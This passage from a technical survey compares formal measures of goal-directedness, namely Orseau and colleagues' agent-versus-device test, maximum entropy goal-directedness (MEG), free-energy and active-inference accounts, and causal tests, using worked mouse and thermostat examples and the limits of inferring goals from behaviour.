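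The gap of 6.9 for the direct path means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow path still counts as an agent's because that balloon is hard to reach by simple rules. The triangle that switched balloons counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals occasionally. With one fixed goal, the agent surprisal would be 92.1 and the device explanation would score better.

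These results depend on the lists. The devices can remember only one move, and a longer list might include one that reaches the balloon just as directly. If the observer allows every possible program, the two categories start to merge, because a program that contains a planner is also a device. The device explanation can then do worse than the agent explanation by at most the penalty for describing the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for the computing time they need. But the scheme does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To offset this, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

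### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance rather than with a list of devices. They derive their model of imperfect pursuit from the maximum-entropy principle instead of assuming ε-greedy mistakes.

The observer starts with a utility function U and considers every average utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, the observer finds the policy that achieves it with the most entropy. Together, these maximum-entropy policies cover every degree of competence at U, from the worst possible performance through random choice to perfection. None of them has any structure beyond what its level of performance requires. The observer then finds the one that best predicts the actual policy π, and subtracts the score of a forecast that treats all options as equally likely:

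$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\log\pi'(d_t\mid o_t)-\log\frac{1}{n_t}\Big)\Big].$$

Here π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U, $d_t$ is the decision at step t, $o_t$ is what the system observes before making it, and $n_t$ is the number of options.

Consider again the mouse that steps towards visible cheese with probability 0.8, with utilities of +1 and −1. The maximum-entropy policies all have the form

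$$\pi_\beta(\text{towards})=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where β is the rationality parameter. A β of zero gives a coin flip, a large β gives almost certain pursuit, and a negative β gives avoidance. The best match for this mouse is β = log 2, since 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. That forecast matches the mouse exactly, so its MEG equals the excess surprise of an observer who expects coin flips, 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

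MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for goal pursuit over random behaviour. If the 0.8 mouse finds the cheese on 16 of 20 runs, those runs are about 47 times as probable under the best goal-based forecast as under coin flips. Each decision can add evidence, so longer tasks allow higher scores.

The definition implies that, in a Markov decision process with a known utility function, the score depends only on the policy's average utility. Over a whole run, the log-probabilities from a maximum-entropy policy average out to β times the utility collected, minus an amount that is the same for every policy. Suppose another mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. It succeeds on 80% of runs overall, so it also scores 0.19, even though the difference between the two sides suggests that something other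 than wanting cheese affects its behaviour. For a known goal, then, MEG measures performance on a scale that accounts for how hard it would be to do that well by chance.

### Properties of the measure

Multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged because the set of maximum-entropy policies stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues show that the score would depend on the scale of the utilities if an observer fixed β at 1 and used them directly. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities from ±1 to ±2 would raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem to pursue the cheese more strongly even though only the scale had changed.

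MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always among the candidates. Its upper limit is the sum of log $n_t$ over all decisions, and a policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal one. Suppose a mouse chooses among three doors, two of which lead to cheese. Even if it always takes the first door, the best goal-based forecast gives each of the two cheese doors a probability of 1/2. The score is log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, compared with 1.10 if only the first door led to cheese, so success at an easy task is weaker evidence of goal pursuit.

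A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If all policies achieve the same average utility, the one with the most entropy is the uniform policy, which predicts the system's actions no better than chance. A mouse, for example, can't affect the weather, so it scores zero for the goal of making it rain, even if its habits are regular.

If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. The class can include every utility function that depends on certain target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to check: one where getting it has higher utility than not getting it, one where getting it has lower utility, and one where the two are equal.

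The theorem on "pseudo-terminal" goals applies when a later variable T gives an observer no further information about a system's decision once the observer knows some variables S. The system is then at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. For example, the mouse on the ice couldn't see the cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. Once an observer knows which square the mouse lands on, the cheese gives no further information about its decision. The observer can therefore replace "it wants cheese" with "it values the right-hand square at 0.9 and the left-hand square at 0.1", and predict its behaviour exactly as well.

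MacDermott and colleagues see a practical advantage in this: an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer needn't trace consequences into the distant future. But the score can't show which of the two is the real goal. For the mouse on the ice, the causal test could show this by using a coin toss to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it lands. MEG can also tell the two apart when the mouse can see the cheese. A mouse that always goes to visible cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese and zero for the right-hand square, because it goes right only when the cheese is there.

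### Computing the score

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues find the maximum-entropy policies by soft value iteration, a method they take from Ziebart's work. It works backwards from the last step, where the value Q of an action is its expected utility. At earlier steps,

$$Q_t(s,d)=\mathbb{E}\Big[U_t+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(s',d')\big)\Big],$$

where s′ is the next state and d′ is the next action. For positive β, the logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum, and as β grows the calculation approaches ordinary planning. The model then chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$.

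If the utility function is known, the algorithm starts with a guess at β and compares the model's average utility with the real policy's. It raises β if the real policy does better and lowers β if the real policy does worse. For the 0.8 mouse, β = 1 gives the model an average utility of 0.76. The mouse averages 0.6, so the algorithm lowers β to about 0.69. There is only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a false one.

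If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network and β together. When β is positive, each adjustment raises the utility of states that the real policy visits more often than the model predicts, and lowers the utility of states it visits less often. This search can miss the best fit, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

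Neither algorithm needs a causal graph. But the observer has to be able to run policies in the environment, so a recording of the system's behaviour isn't enough.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. With probability 0.3, the wind pushes the agent one square further up than its chosen move would take it.

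In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy for each version. They then scored each policy against the reward function it was optimal for ("known utility") and against the best utility function over squares that a small neural network could find ("fitted utility").

| Goal squares | Known utility | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
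| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They attribute the fall in the known-utility score to the larger goal region, which lets more policies do well, as with the two doors that lead to cheese. The slight rise at four squares is an exception. The fitted score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that policy better than the actual reward function does.

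In these figures, the fitted score with one goal square is below the known one, although the fitted algorithm is supposed to find the best utility function available. The lower-bound problem probably explains this. With four goal squares, the best-fitting goal is narrower than the goal that produced the policy. A high fitted score is therefore good evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but not that it is the goal the designer specified.

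In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the policies partly random, with a higher ε meaning more randomness. At ε = 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the fitted utility. The scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9 at ε = 0.5, and to 0.008 and 0.091 at ε = 0.9. The researchers explain that as a policy becomes more uniform, it stops looking goal-directed towards anything.

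That explains the general decline, but not why the known-utility score falls so sharply, from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 with just 10% randomness. The drop is probably so steep because a maximum-entropy policy makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while an ε-greedy policy is as likely to step off a cliff as to take a harmless detour.

Suppose a system faces ten choices between a right and a wrong move. The wrong move loses 1 unit of utility in nine of them and 100 in the tenth, and the system chooses it 5% of the time in each. A high β would give the larger mistake almost no probability, so the forecast would score terribly whenever that mistake happened. The best β is about 0.045, which treats the other nine choices as little better than coin flips. The total score is then 0.64, compared with 4.95 for a utility function that makes all ten mistakes equally bad. On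 this reading, a low score for a known goal may only show that the system's mistakes don't match the model. The ε-greedy agents of Orseau and colleagues would probably have matched the CliffWorld policies much better.

### Objections to the definition

A mouse that avoids the cheese with probability 0.8 gets the same score, 0.19, as one that goes to it with probability 0.8. A policy that minimizes a utility function can get as high a score for goal-directedness towards it as one that maximizes it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the policy's performance is an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes it can give the score a minus sign whenever the policy does worse than random choice. An observer who wants to know which of two opposite goals a system has should use this simple fix.

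Rajcic and Søgaard object that the definition confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Since no route leads to cheese, every route is optimal, and random wandering can't be distinguished from searching. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero. They argue that this doesn't mean the mouse has no goal, because every behaviour in this maze scores zero and so all are equally goal-directed.

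MacDermott and colleagues can agree, because they interpret a low score as a lack of evidence. But the scores can jump awkwardly. Suppose the mouse follows a smell with probability 0.8, and the smell leads to cheese only one time in a hundred. The mouse still scores 0.19, because making the cheese rarer only shrinks the differences in utility, and the measure doesn't depend on their scale. If the chance of cheese falls to exactly zero, the score also drops to zero, although the mouse behaves the same way. An observer can avoid this jump by including some chance of cheese in the model, but has to choose to do so.

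The other case replaces the cheese with a black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the modeller formalises the example. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, all policies achieve the same utility, so the score is zero even if the modeller draws an arrow from the mouse's choice to the outcome. But if the modeller also gives utility for getting there quickly, and one route is shorter, the score can be positive.

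This dependence on the modeller is one reason they think such measures capture only how well a model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on the incentives that human override creates for goal-directed systems, treats the dependence as an answer to this worry, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. This makes disagreements about goals easier to settle, but it doesn't show that the goal is in the system.

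The worry about ability also applies when there is plenty of cheese. Suppose a mouse always follows its nose, and its nose is right 80% of the time. If the modeller treats the smell as what the mouse observes, the mouse scores the full 0.69. If the modeller assumes the mouse can see the cheese, it scores 0.19, and its poor sense of smell looks like weak motivation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tries to separate ability from motivation by comparing a language model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means the model used them fully, 0 means it did no better than random, and a negative score means it did worse than random. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore score 1 without building the best possible tower. But the observer has to estimate the model's abilities separately,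 and a score above 1 means the estimate was wrong.

Comparing a goal with chance is also a much weaker test than comparing it with a simple rule. In the *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, the trained policy collected the coin only slightly more often than the program that chose at random among three rightward moves. If only collecting the coin has utility, the two would probably get similar MEG scores for that goal. Both scores could be well above zero, because MEG's baseline presses every button equally often, which is a poor way to cross a level. A device list like the one Orseau and colleagues use would include the rightward program as a rival explanation, but MEG's baseline doesn't.

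A more practical objection is that MEG may be intractable to compute for systems with many variables, as MacDermott and colleagues warn. They ran their own experiments on a laptop. Sampling can replace some of the exact steps, but the result is then only an approximate lower bound. They hoped to apply MEG to neural networks by fitting utility functions to a network's hidden states. No published study seems to have computed MEG for anything much larger than CliffWorld, and work on language models has used simpler comparisons.

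*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, with optimal moves in grids 7 to 15 squares across. The model chose fewer optimal moves in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. Another set of grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. A comparison with the optimal policy counts these moves as mistakes. MEG with a fitted utility function could treat the key as something the model values, though the moves might equally come from a habit of collecting keys.

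## How the three formalisms are related

The policies that MEG uses as forecasts also minimise a free energy. The free-energy and maximum-entropy traditions therefore share a formula, although they use it for different purposes. The causal test doesn't reduce to that formula, because the test depends on what a system would do if its environment worked differently.

### The shared formula

Consider a single decision, and hold fixed what the system observes. For a policy π and a utility function U, let

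$$F(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - H(\pi).$$

F is lower for policies that achieve more utility and for policies that are more random, and β sets how much utility counts against randomness. Now let π_β be the policy that chooses each action d with probability e^(βU(d))/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(βU) over all the actions. Then βU(d) = log π_β(d) + log Z, and substituting this into the definition gives

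$$F(\pi) = -\log Z + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

Since Z doesn't depend on π and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_β, the policy with the lowest free energy is π_β. Variational free energy has the same form, because it is the divergence of a belief from the true posterior plus a surprisal. The policy π corresponds to the belief, π_β to the posterior and −log Z to the surprisal.

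The mouse that can see the cheese has utilities of +1 and −1. With β = log 2, Z is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the lowest possible free energy is −log 2.5, or −0.916.

| Policy | −βE[U] | −H | F | Divergence from π_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 | −0.416 | −0.500 | −0.916 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0.223 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.223 |

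At this β, the perfect mouse and the coin-flipper have the same free energy, so free energy at a fixed β can't measure how well a mouse pursues cheese. MEG avoids the problem by trying every β. A forecast π_β gives the mouse's actions an average log-probability of −H(π) − KL(π‖π_β). Choosing the best β and subtracting the score of a uniform forecast over n actions, −log n, gives

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \log n - H(\pi) - \min_\beta \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

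The first two terms measure how much more predictable the behaviour is than random choice. The last term is the part of that predictability that the goal doesn't explain. For the 0.8 mouse, the sum is 0.693 − 0.500 − 0 = 0.193, which agrees with the earlier result of 0.19.

The same decomposition works for several observations if the observer averages over them and uses one β throughout. The mouse that always finds the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right, has the same MEG score as the 0.8 mouse. But its behaviour contains 0.36 of order, and wanting cheese leaves 0.16 of that unexplained, whereas it explains all the order in the 0.8 mouse's behaviour. An observer who reported the unexplained part alongside the score would know to look for another influence on the first mouse.

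The leftover is informative only if the observer's choice of utility function is restricted. If each action's utility is the logarithm of its probability under π, and β = 1, then π_β is identical to π and the leftover is zero. This works for every policy, including that of the robot that only twitches. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions. Da Costa and colleagues impose no such restriction in their 2024 derivation of agency from physics, because they infer a system's preferences from whatever usually happens to it.

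### Control as inference

Engineers have also arrived at this formula by treating the choice of an action as inference, an approach called control as inference. They add a variable to their model that records whether a step was "optimal", and make the probability that the step was optimal rise exponentially with the reward. They then infer which action the agent took, given that the step was optimal.

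For the mouse with β = log 2, suppose that a step towards the cheese always counts as optimal and a step away counts as optimal one time in four. (The ratio is e^(−2β), because the utilities differ by 2.) If the mouse chooses its step by flipping a coin and an observer learns only that the step was optimal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 that the step was towards the cheese, which is the same probability as in the 0.8 policy.

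Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, point out that this method can produce reckless agents. Suppose one action has a certain utility of 0, and another is a gamble with an equal chance of +2 or −2. If β is 1, an observer who learns that the outcome was optimal should assign the gamble a probability of 0.79, since the most likely explanation is that the agent gambled and won. But an agent that chose the gamble for this reason would be acting as if it could make itself win. The usual remedy is to hold the predicted effects of each action fixed and infer only the action. Each action then gets a probability of 0.5, because both have an average utility of 0. Maximum *causal* entropy avoids the same mistake by counting only the randomness in the system's choices.

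### What active inference adds

Control as inference keeps its predictions about the world separate from its goal, whereas active inference encodes the goal as a prior probability. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the result as a biased generative model that predicts desired outcomes. According to Millidge and colleagues, this difference gives active inference its term for expected information gain. Control as inference lacks that term and explores only by making its actions more random.

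Information gain can badly mislead an observer who uses MEG. The mouse described earlier prefers a warm spot to a cold one, by 0.6 to 0.4, but goes to the cold spot with probability 0.57 because it can smell where the cheese is from there. If the observer uses the logarithm of the mouse's preferences as the utility function, the best-fitting β is about −0.71. This describes a mouse that avoids warmth, although the score is only 0.01. Once the cheese is in plain view, the mouse goes to the warm spot with probability 0.6, and the best-fitting β is 1. The mouse's preferences are the same in both cases, but MEG's forecasts have no separate term for curiosity, so information counts only if it helps the mouse obtain utility later.

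The two approaches are more similar when no information is hidden from the agent. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) make the preferred probability of each state proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward. As β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. With active inference's standard method, however, their guarantee of the best possible actions holds only when the agent plans one step ahead. That method scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can undervalue a first move that lets the agent react to what happens next. A newer method, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes the agent will respond well to whatever state it reaches. With this method, the guarantee holds for any finite number of steps.

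At finite β, the approaches still differ in which kind of randomness they favour. Suppose three squares are equally good. A dry path leads to one of them, and an icy path leads to either of the other two with equal probability. MEG predicts that the mouse takes each path half the time. In Da Costa and colleagues' version, expected free energy is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones, which is log 3 = 1.10 for the dry path and log 1.5 = 0.41 for the icy one, so the mouse takes the icy path two times in three. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, but the mouse cannot control which of the two squares it reaches on the icy path.

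Some recent work tries to bring planning back under variational free energy. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) add priors to the agent's model that favour informative actions, and show that its variational free energy then equals the average expected free energy of its plans plus a complexity term. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) adds a further correction that cancels the reward variational free energy gives for random actions. In the simple mouse example, cancelling that reward leaves only −βE[U], which is lowest for the mouse that always goes to the cheese, at −0.693, compared with −0.416 for the 0.8 mouse. So a mouse that minimises free energy can be predicted to follow either policy, depending on the version of the theory.

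Researchers also disagree about whether goals belong among an agent's beliefs. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, which is the standard position. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) argues that desired outcomes shouldn't count as prior knowledge, and makes information-seeking a constraint on planning instead. Under that constraint, the drive to seek information can switch off, whereas a prior gives it a fixed weight. If the objection is right, an agent's goals should be easier to separate from its beliefs, at least for the engineer who built it.

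### Whose probabilities are they?

Both traditions draw on the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who argued that a forecaster should choose the most random distribution that fits what they know. Suppose a mouse chooses among three doors, two of which lead to cheese, and the forecaster knows only that the mouse gets cheese 80% of the time. Many policies would achieve this, but the most random one gives each cheese door a probability of 0.4 and the third door 0.2. If cheese has a utility of +1 and no cheese has −1, the same policy minimises the free energy F when β is about 0.35. Maximising entropy with the average utility fixed therefore gives the same policy as minimising free energy with the right β.

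In Jaynes's method, the constraint is fixed in advance. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) describes variational inference as a generalisation of this method in which the constraint term can change with the system's state. Beck and Ramstead go in the other direction and derive a free energy from maximum calibre, which is Jaynes's principle applied to whole paths. They start with a rough probabilistic description of the physics, add constraints on what happens at an object's boundary, and look for the distribution over paths that meets those constraints and stays as close as possible to the original description.

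*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) calls the free energy principle and constrained maximum entropy "dual", meaning that they describe the same situation from opposite sides of the boundary. The free energy principle concerns a system's beliefs about its environment, while maximum entropy concerns an observer's beliefs about the system. Swapping free energy for constrained entropy, and internal states for external ones, converts one description into the other. For the thermometer, the free energy principle describes what the column's height encodes about the room, and maximum entropy describes what an observer should expect the column to do.

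MEG is defined from the observer's point of view. The value β = log 2 is a parameter of the best forecast of the mouse's choices, and the calculation doesn't require the mouse to contain a β or a belief about cheese. The duality doesn't require this either. It shows that the mouse's choices have the form of a posterior, which doesn't establish that the mouse infers anything.

Beck and Ramstead connect boundaries to goals more specifically. If two agents' boundaries have the same long-run statistics, then under the assumptions of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning the agents have the same reward function. An observer who accepts those assumptions can therefore infer a reward from a record of the boundary. But one of the assumptions is that the system is pursuing some reward, and a test of agency is supposed to find out whether it is.

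### Why observation can't show direction

The causal test depends on the direction of influence, which a statistical boundary may not determine. Suppose X, Y and Z are switches. X is on or off with equal probability, Y copies X 90% of the time, and Z copies Y 90% of the time. Influence runs from X to Y to Z, and X and Z are independent once Y is known, so Y is a Markov blanket between them. Now suppose the influence runs the other way, so that Z is on or off with equal probability, Y copies Z and X copies Y, with the same 90% accuracy. Every combination of switches has the same probability in both cases, and Y is still the blanket.

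Passive observation can't distinguish the two arrangements, but one intervention can. If an experimenter turns X on, Z will be on with probability 0.82 in the first arrangement and 0.5 in the second. Similarly, the zeros in the thermometer's precision matrix would be the same if the column drove the bulb and the bulb heated the room. A blanket found from observations alone therefore doesn't show whether a system responds to its surroundings or controls them. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) relies on causal direction to separate a blanket's sensory states from its active ones.

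Free-energy researchers usually have more than a list of independences. Friston and colleagues define a particle by its dynamical couplings. The equations for these couplings specify a direction, so anyone who knows them can predict what heating the bulb will do. But the equations and the independences aren't interchangeable, because two parts of a system can be independent given the blanket and still be dynamically coupled, as *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* points out.

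Even a complete set of couplings describes only one environment. Friston and colleagues assume that the rule of motion f stays the same over the period they study, and they set aside slower changes such as learning. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues changes the part of that rule that determines how the surroundings respond to the system's actions, then checks whether the system's own part changes in response. Altering the thermostat's heater changes the equation for the room but not the one for the switch. An observer can write free-energy equations for the thermostat before and after the alteration, but has to compare them to find that the thermostat didn't adapt.

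MEG has a similar limitation, since it scores a policy in one environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that running MEG on data from interventions might solve this, but leave it to future work. The result would depend on whether the observer fits β separately to each environment. Suppose two mice on the ice can't see the cheese and always go right, where it usually is. The experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left and gives them time to learn. One mouse switches to always going left, and the other keeps going right. If the observer fits a separate β to each environment, both mice score 0.69 both times, because MEG gives the maximum score for reliably avoiding cheese too. If the observer uses the same β for both environments, the mouse that adapted still averages 0.69. The other scores zero, because any β that helps to predict its behavior in one environment makes the prediction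 worse in the other.

### A combined definition

A commenter on an online forum has proposed a definition that joins active inference to the causal test. A system is an agent to an observer who predicts its behaviour by assuming that it acts using its own generative model. The model must also depend on the system's environment, for instance by learning from it. The commenter took this condition from Kenton and colleagues. Like MEG, the definition starts from an observer's predictions, but it requires the observer to attribute a model to the system.

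By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent if an observer can predict it from its switching rule alone. A mouse that learns where the cheese usually is could be one, if the observer can't predict where it will go without considering what it has learned. The definition isn't yet a test because it doesn't specify how much attributing a model to the system must improve the prediction.

The commenter considered "having its own model" the shakiest part of the definition, and suggested that the system must store, run and update the model within its own boundary. If some of this happens outside, the commenter suggested widening the boundary, as Kenton and colleagues do when they include a thermostat's designers. Another participant objected that keeping a representation accurate normally depends on things far outside whatever holds it. Students rely on teachers and notebooks to keep their knowledge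 accurate, and a telescope gives a true picture of a star only while the space between them stays clear. An observer who widened the boundary to include all such things would have to count the empty space as part of the telescope.

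## Whether a goal fitted to behaviour says anything about the system

After drawing a boundary around a system, an observer still has to choose a goal for it, and usually many goals fit its behaviour. Whether a good fit is informative depends on what the observer held fixed while looking for it. If the observer could adjust everything, some goal would have fitted any behaviour.

### Many rewards for one policy

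Suppose a mouse can go left or right and always goes right. Rewards of 1 for right and 0 for left would explain this, and so would 100 for right and 99 for left. A reward of 5 for both would also explain it, because going right is then as good as going left. Always going right is optimal whenever the reward for right is at least as large as the reward for left. Optimality alone therefore can't distinguish a mouse that wants to be on the right from one that doesn't care.

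A model of how the mouse makes mistakes rules out the constant reward. If the mouse goes right with probability 0.8, the maximum-entropy model fits only when β times the reward for going right minus the reward for going left, taken as a single difference, is log 4 (about 1.39). A constant reward makes both directions equally likely, so it doesn't fit. But the observer can still choose between a mouse that prefers going right and sometimes slips (positive β) and one that prefers going left and usually gets it wrong (negative β).

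Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann generalised this problem in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour, which could come from a good planner with some reward, a planner that does as badly as possible on the opposite reward, or a planner that ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule. In the last case the reward can be zero everywhere.

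Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest of these explanations doesn't settle which one is right. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Each planner and reward together generate the policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most a fixed amount longer than the program for the simplest pair. Adding a few lines to the policy's program, "follow this policy, and let the reward be zero", turns it into a pair with no goal. The program for this pair is therefore also at most a fixed amount longer than the program for the simplest one.

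The true explanation may well be longer, since it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. An observer can't tell which from the games alone without assuming something about how players make mistakes. MEG assumes that mistakes become exponentially rarer the more they set back the goal. If a system's mistakes don't follow that pattern, the best-fitting goal may not be the system's own. Even in CliffWorld, where the researchers knew which reward had produced the policy, a different goal sometimes fitted better.

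### Goals that list the actions

Fixing the model of mistakes isn't enough if the utility function can be anything. A robot might make the same irregular sequence of 20 twitches on every run, ten moving it one step left and ten moving it one step right, so that it ends where it started. An observer could give this sequence a utility of 1 and every other sequence 0. Only one policy is optimal for that utility function, and as β grows, the probability MEG assigns to each twitch approaches 1. The robot scores 20 log 2 = 13.86, the highest possible score for 20 choices between two options.

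MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score if utility can depend on the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough. They conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

Their remedy is to leave actions out of the target variables. If utility can depend only on where the robot ends up, the best available goal is "finish at the starting point". Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 184,756 end there, and all of these are equally likely under that goal. The robot's score falls to log(1,048,576/184,756) = 1.74. If someone lifts the robot off the floor, so that twitching no longer moves it, the score is zero.

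But this remedy fails if the remaining variables record the actions indirectly. If the observer measures the robot's position after every twitch and allows utility to depend on the whole record, the observer can work out the twitches from the positions, and the score returns to 13.86. Measuring too little causes the opposite error, because a system that strongly pursues something the observer didn't measure may get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score can also change when the observer replaces a yes-or-no variable with a finer one. They therefore treat the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

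Leaving out the actions makes it possible for a system to fail. But a robot that merely follows the rule "step right" still scores 13.86 for its final position, because only one sequence of actions ends 20 steps to the right.

### Preferring whatever usually happens

The free-energy tradition has a similar problem. Friston and colleagues define the cost of a sensory path as its surprisal, given the probabilities that characterise the particle. The most probable paths therefore have the lowest cost, and Friston and colleagues suggest interpreting them as the paths the particle prefers.

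The thermostat's bulb usually stays near 20 degrees, so under the free-energy definition it prefers readings near 20. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep it running until the room settles at the lowest temperature the machine can reach. Very cold readings are then typical, so by the same definition the thermostat now prefers the cold, although nothing inside it has changed. This failure to adapt counts against the thermostat under the causal test, but it can't under the free-energy definition, because the preference changes to match whatever happens.

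Free-energy researchers have accused their rivals of the same circularity. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) objects that theories of reward explain behaviour by saying it maximises value, when value is just whatever optimal behaviour maximises. The paper replaces reward with the agent's prior beliefs about which states it will occupy. These beliefs come from slower processes such as learning and natural selection.

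This answer works if someone can investigate the prior's origin separately from the behaviour. A biologist who knows that a species of fish evolved in salt water can predict what one of the fish will do in a tank that is salty at one end, before seeing it swim. But if the only evidence for the prior is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, the explanation is still circular, even if the prior is called a belief instead of a reward.

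### The complete class theorem

Researchers often justify reading beliefs into behaviour by citing Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. It concerns decision rules, which turn observations into actions. A loss function scores each action in each possible state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference Lecture Four*, gives the theorem for finitely many states and observations. If rules can include random choices, every admissible rule minimises expected loss under some prior. Conversely, a rule that minimises expected loss under a prior that gives every state a positive probability is admissible. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules may correspond only to a limit of priors.

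Suppose cheese lies on the left or the right, and the mouse smells it from the correct side 80% of the time. The loss is 1 if the mouse misses the cheese and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Misses when cheese is left | Misses when cheese is right | Prior probability of "right" that makes the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the smell | 20% | 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always go right | 100% | 0% | 0.8 or more |
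| Always go left | 0% | 100% | 0.2 or less |
| Go against the smell | 80% | 80% | None |

The last rule isn't admissible, because following the smell is better wherever the cheese is. With the loss fixed, then, some behaviour is inadmissible, so the theorem doesn't show that any behaviour is optimal for any preferences, although Friston and colleagues' summary in their work on particles would suggest it does.

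If the observer can also choose the loss, though, the mouse that goes against the smell can be described as very good at avoiding cheese. Different combinations of beliefs and losses can also explain the same behaviour. A mouse that always goes right may be at least 80% sure that the cheese is there, or it may think both sides equally likely but mind missing cheese on the right at least four times as much as missing it on the left. Its choices in this setting cannot show which explanation is correct.

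*Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that any network in a certain class implicitly performs active inference under some generative model. If so, learning that a particular network in the class performs active inference doesn't tell us whether it has goals, since all the others perform it too. Learning which generative model it has might tell us, but only if something other than its behaviour determines the loss.

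Defenders of the free energy principle reply that it was never a hypothesis about which things have goals. Friston and colleagues call it an "account or method" that a scientist can apply to any thing. The scientist uses it to write down a generative model of a specific system, and that model can be wrong. For example, someone might model the *CoinRun* network as expecting to reach the right-hand wall, and predict that it will take a long detour to get there. If the network gets stuck instead, the model is wrong.

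This is a good defence of the principle, but it means any evidence for a goal has to come from the specific model and how it compares with rival models.

### Penalties and new data

MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complicated goals to avoid trivial ones. Listing the robot's 20 irregular twitches takes 20 bits, or 13.86 in MEG's units, so a penalty equal to the length of the list cancels the score. "Reach the cheese" takes the same few words however long the maze is, so a mouse that makes enough good choices can offset the penalty.

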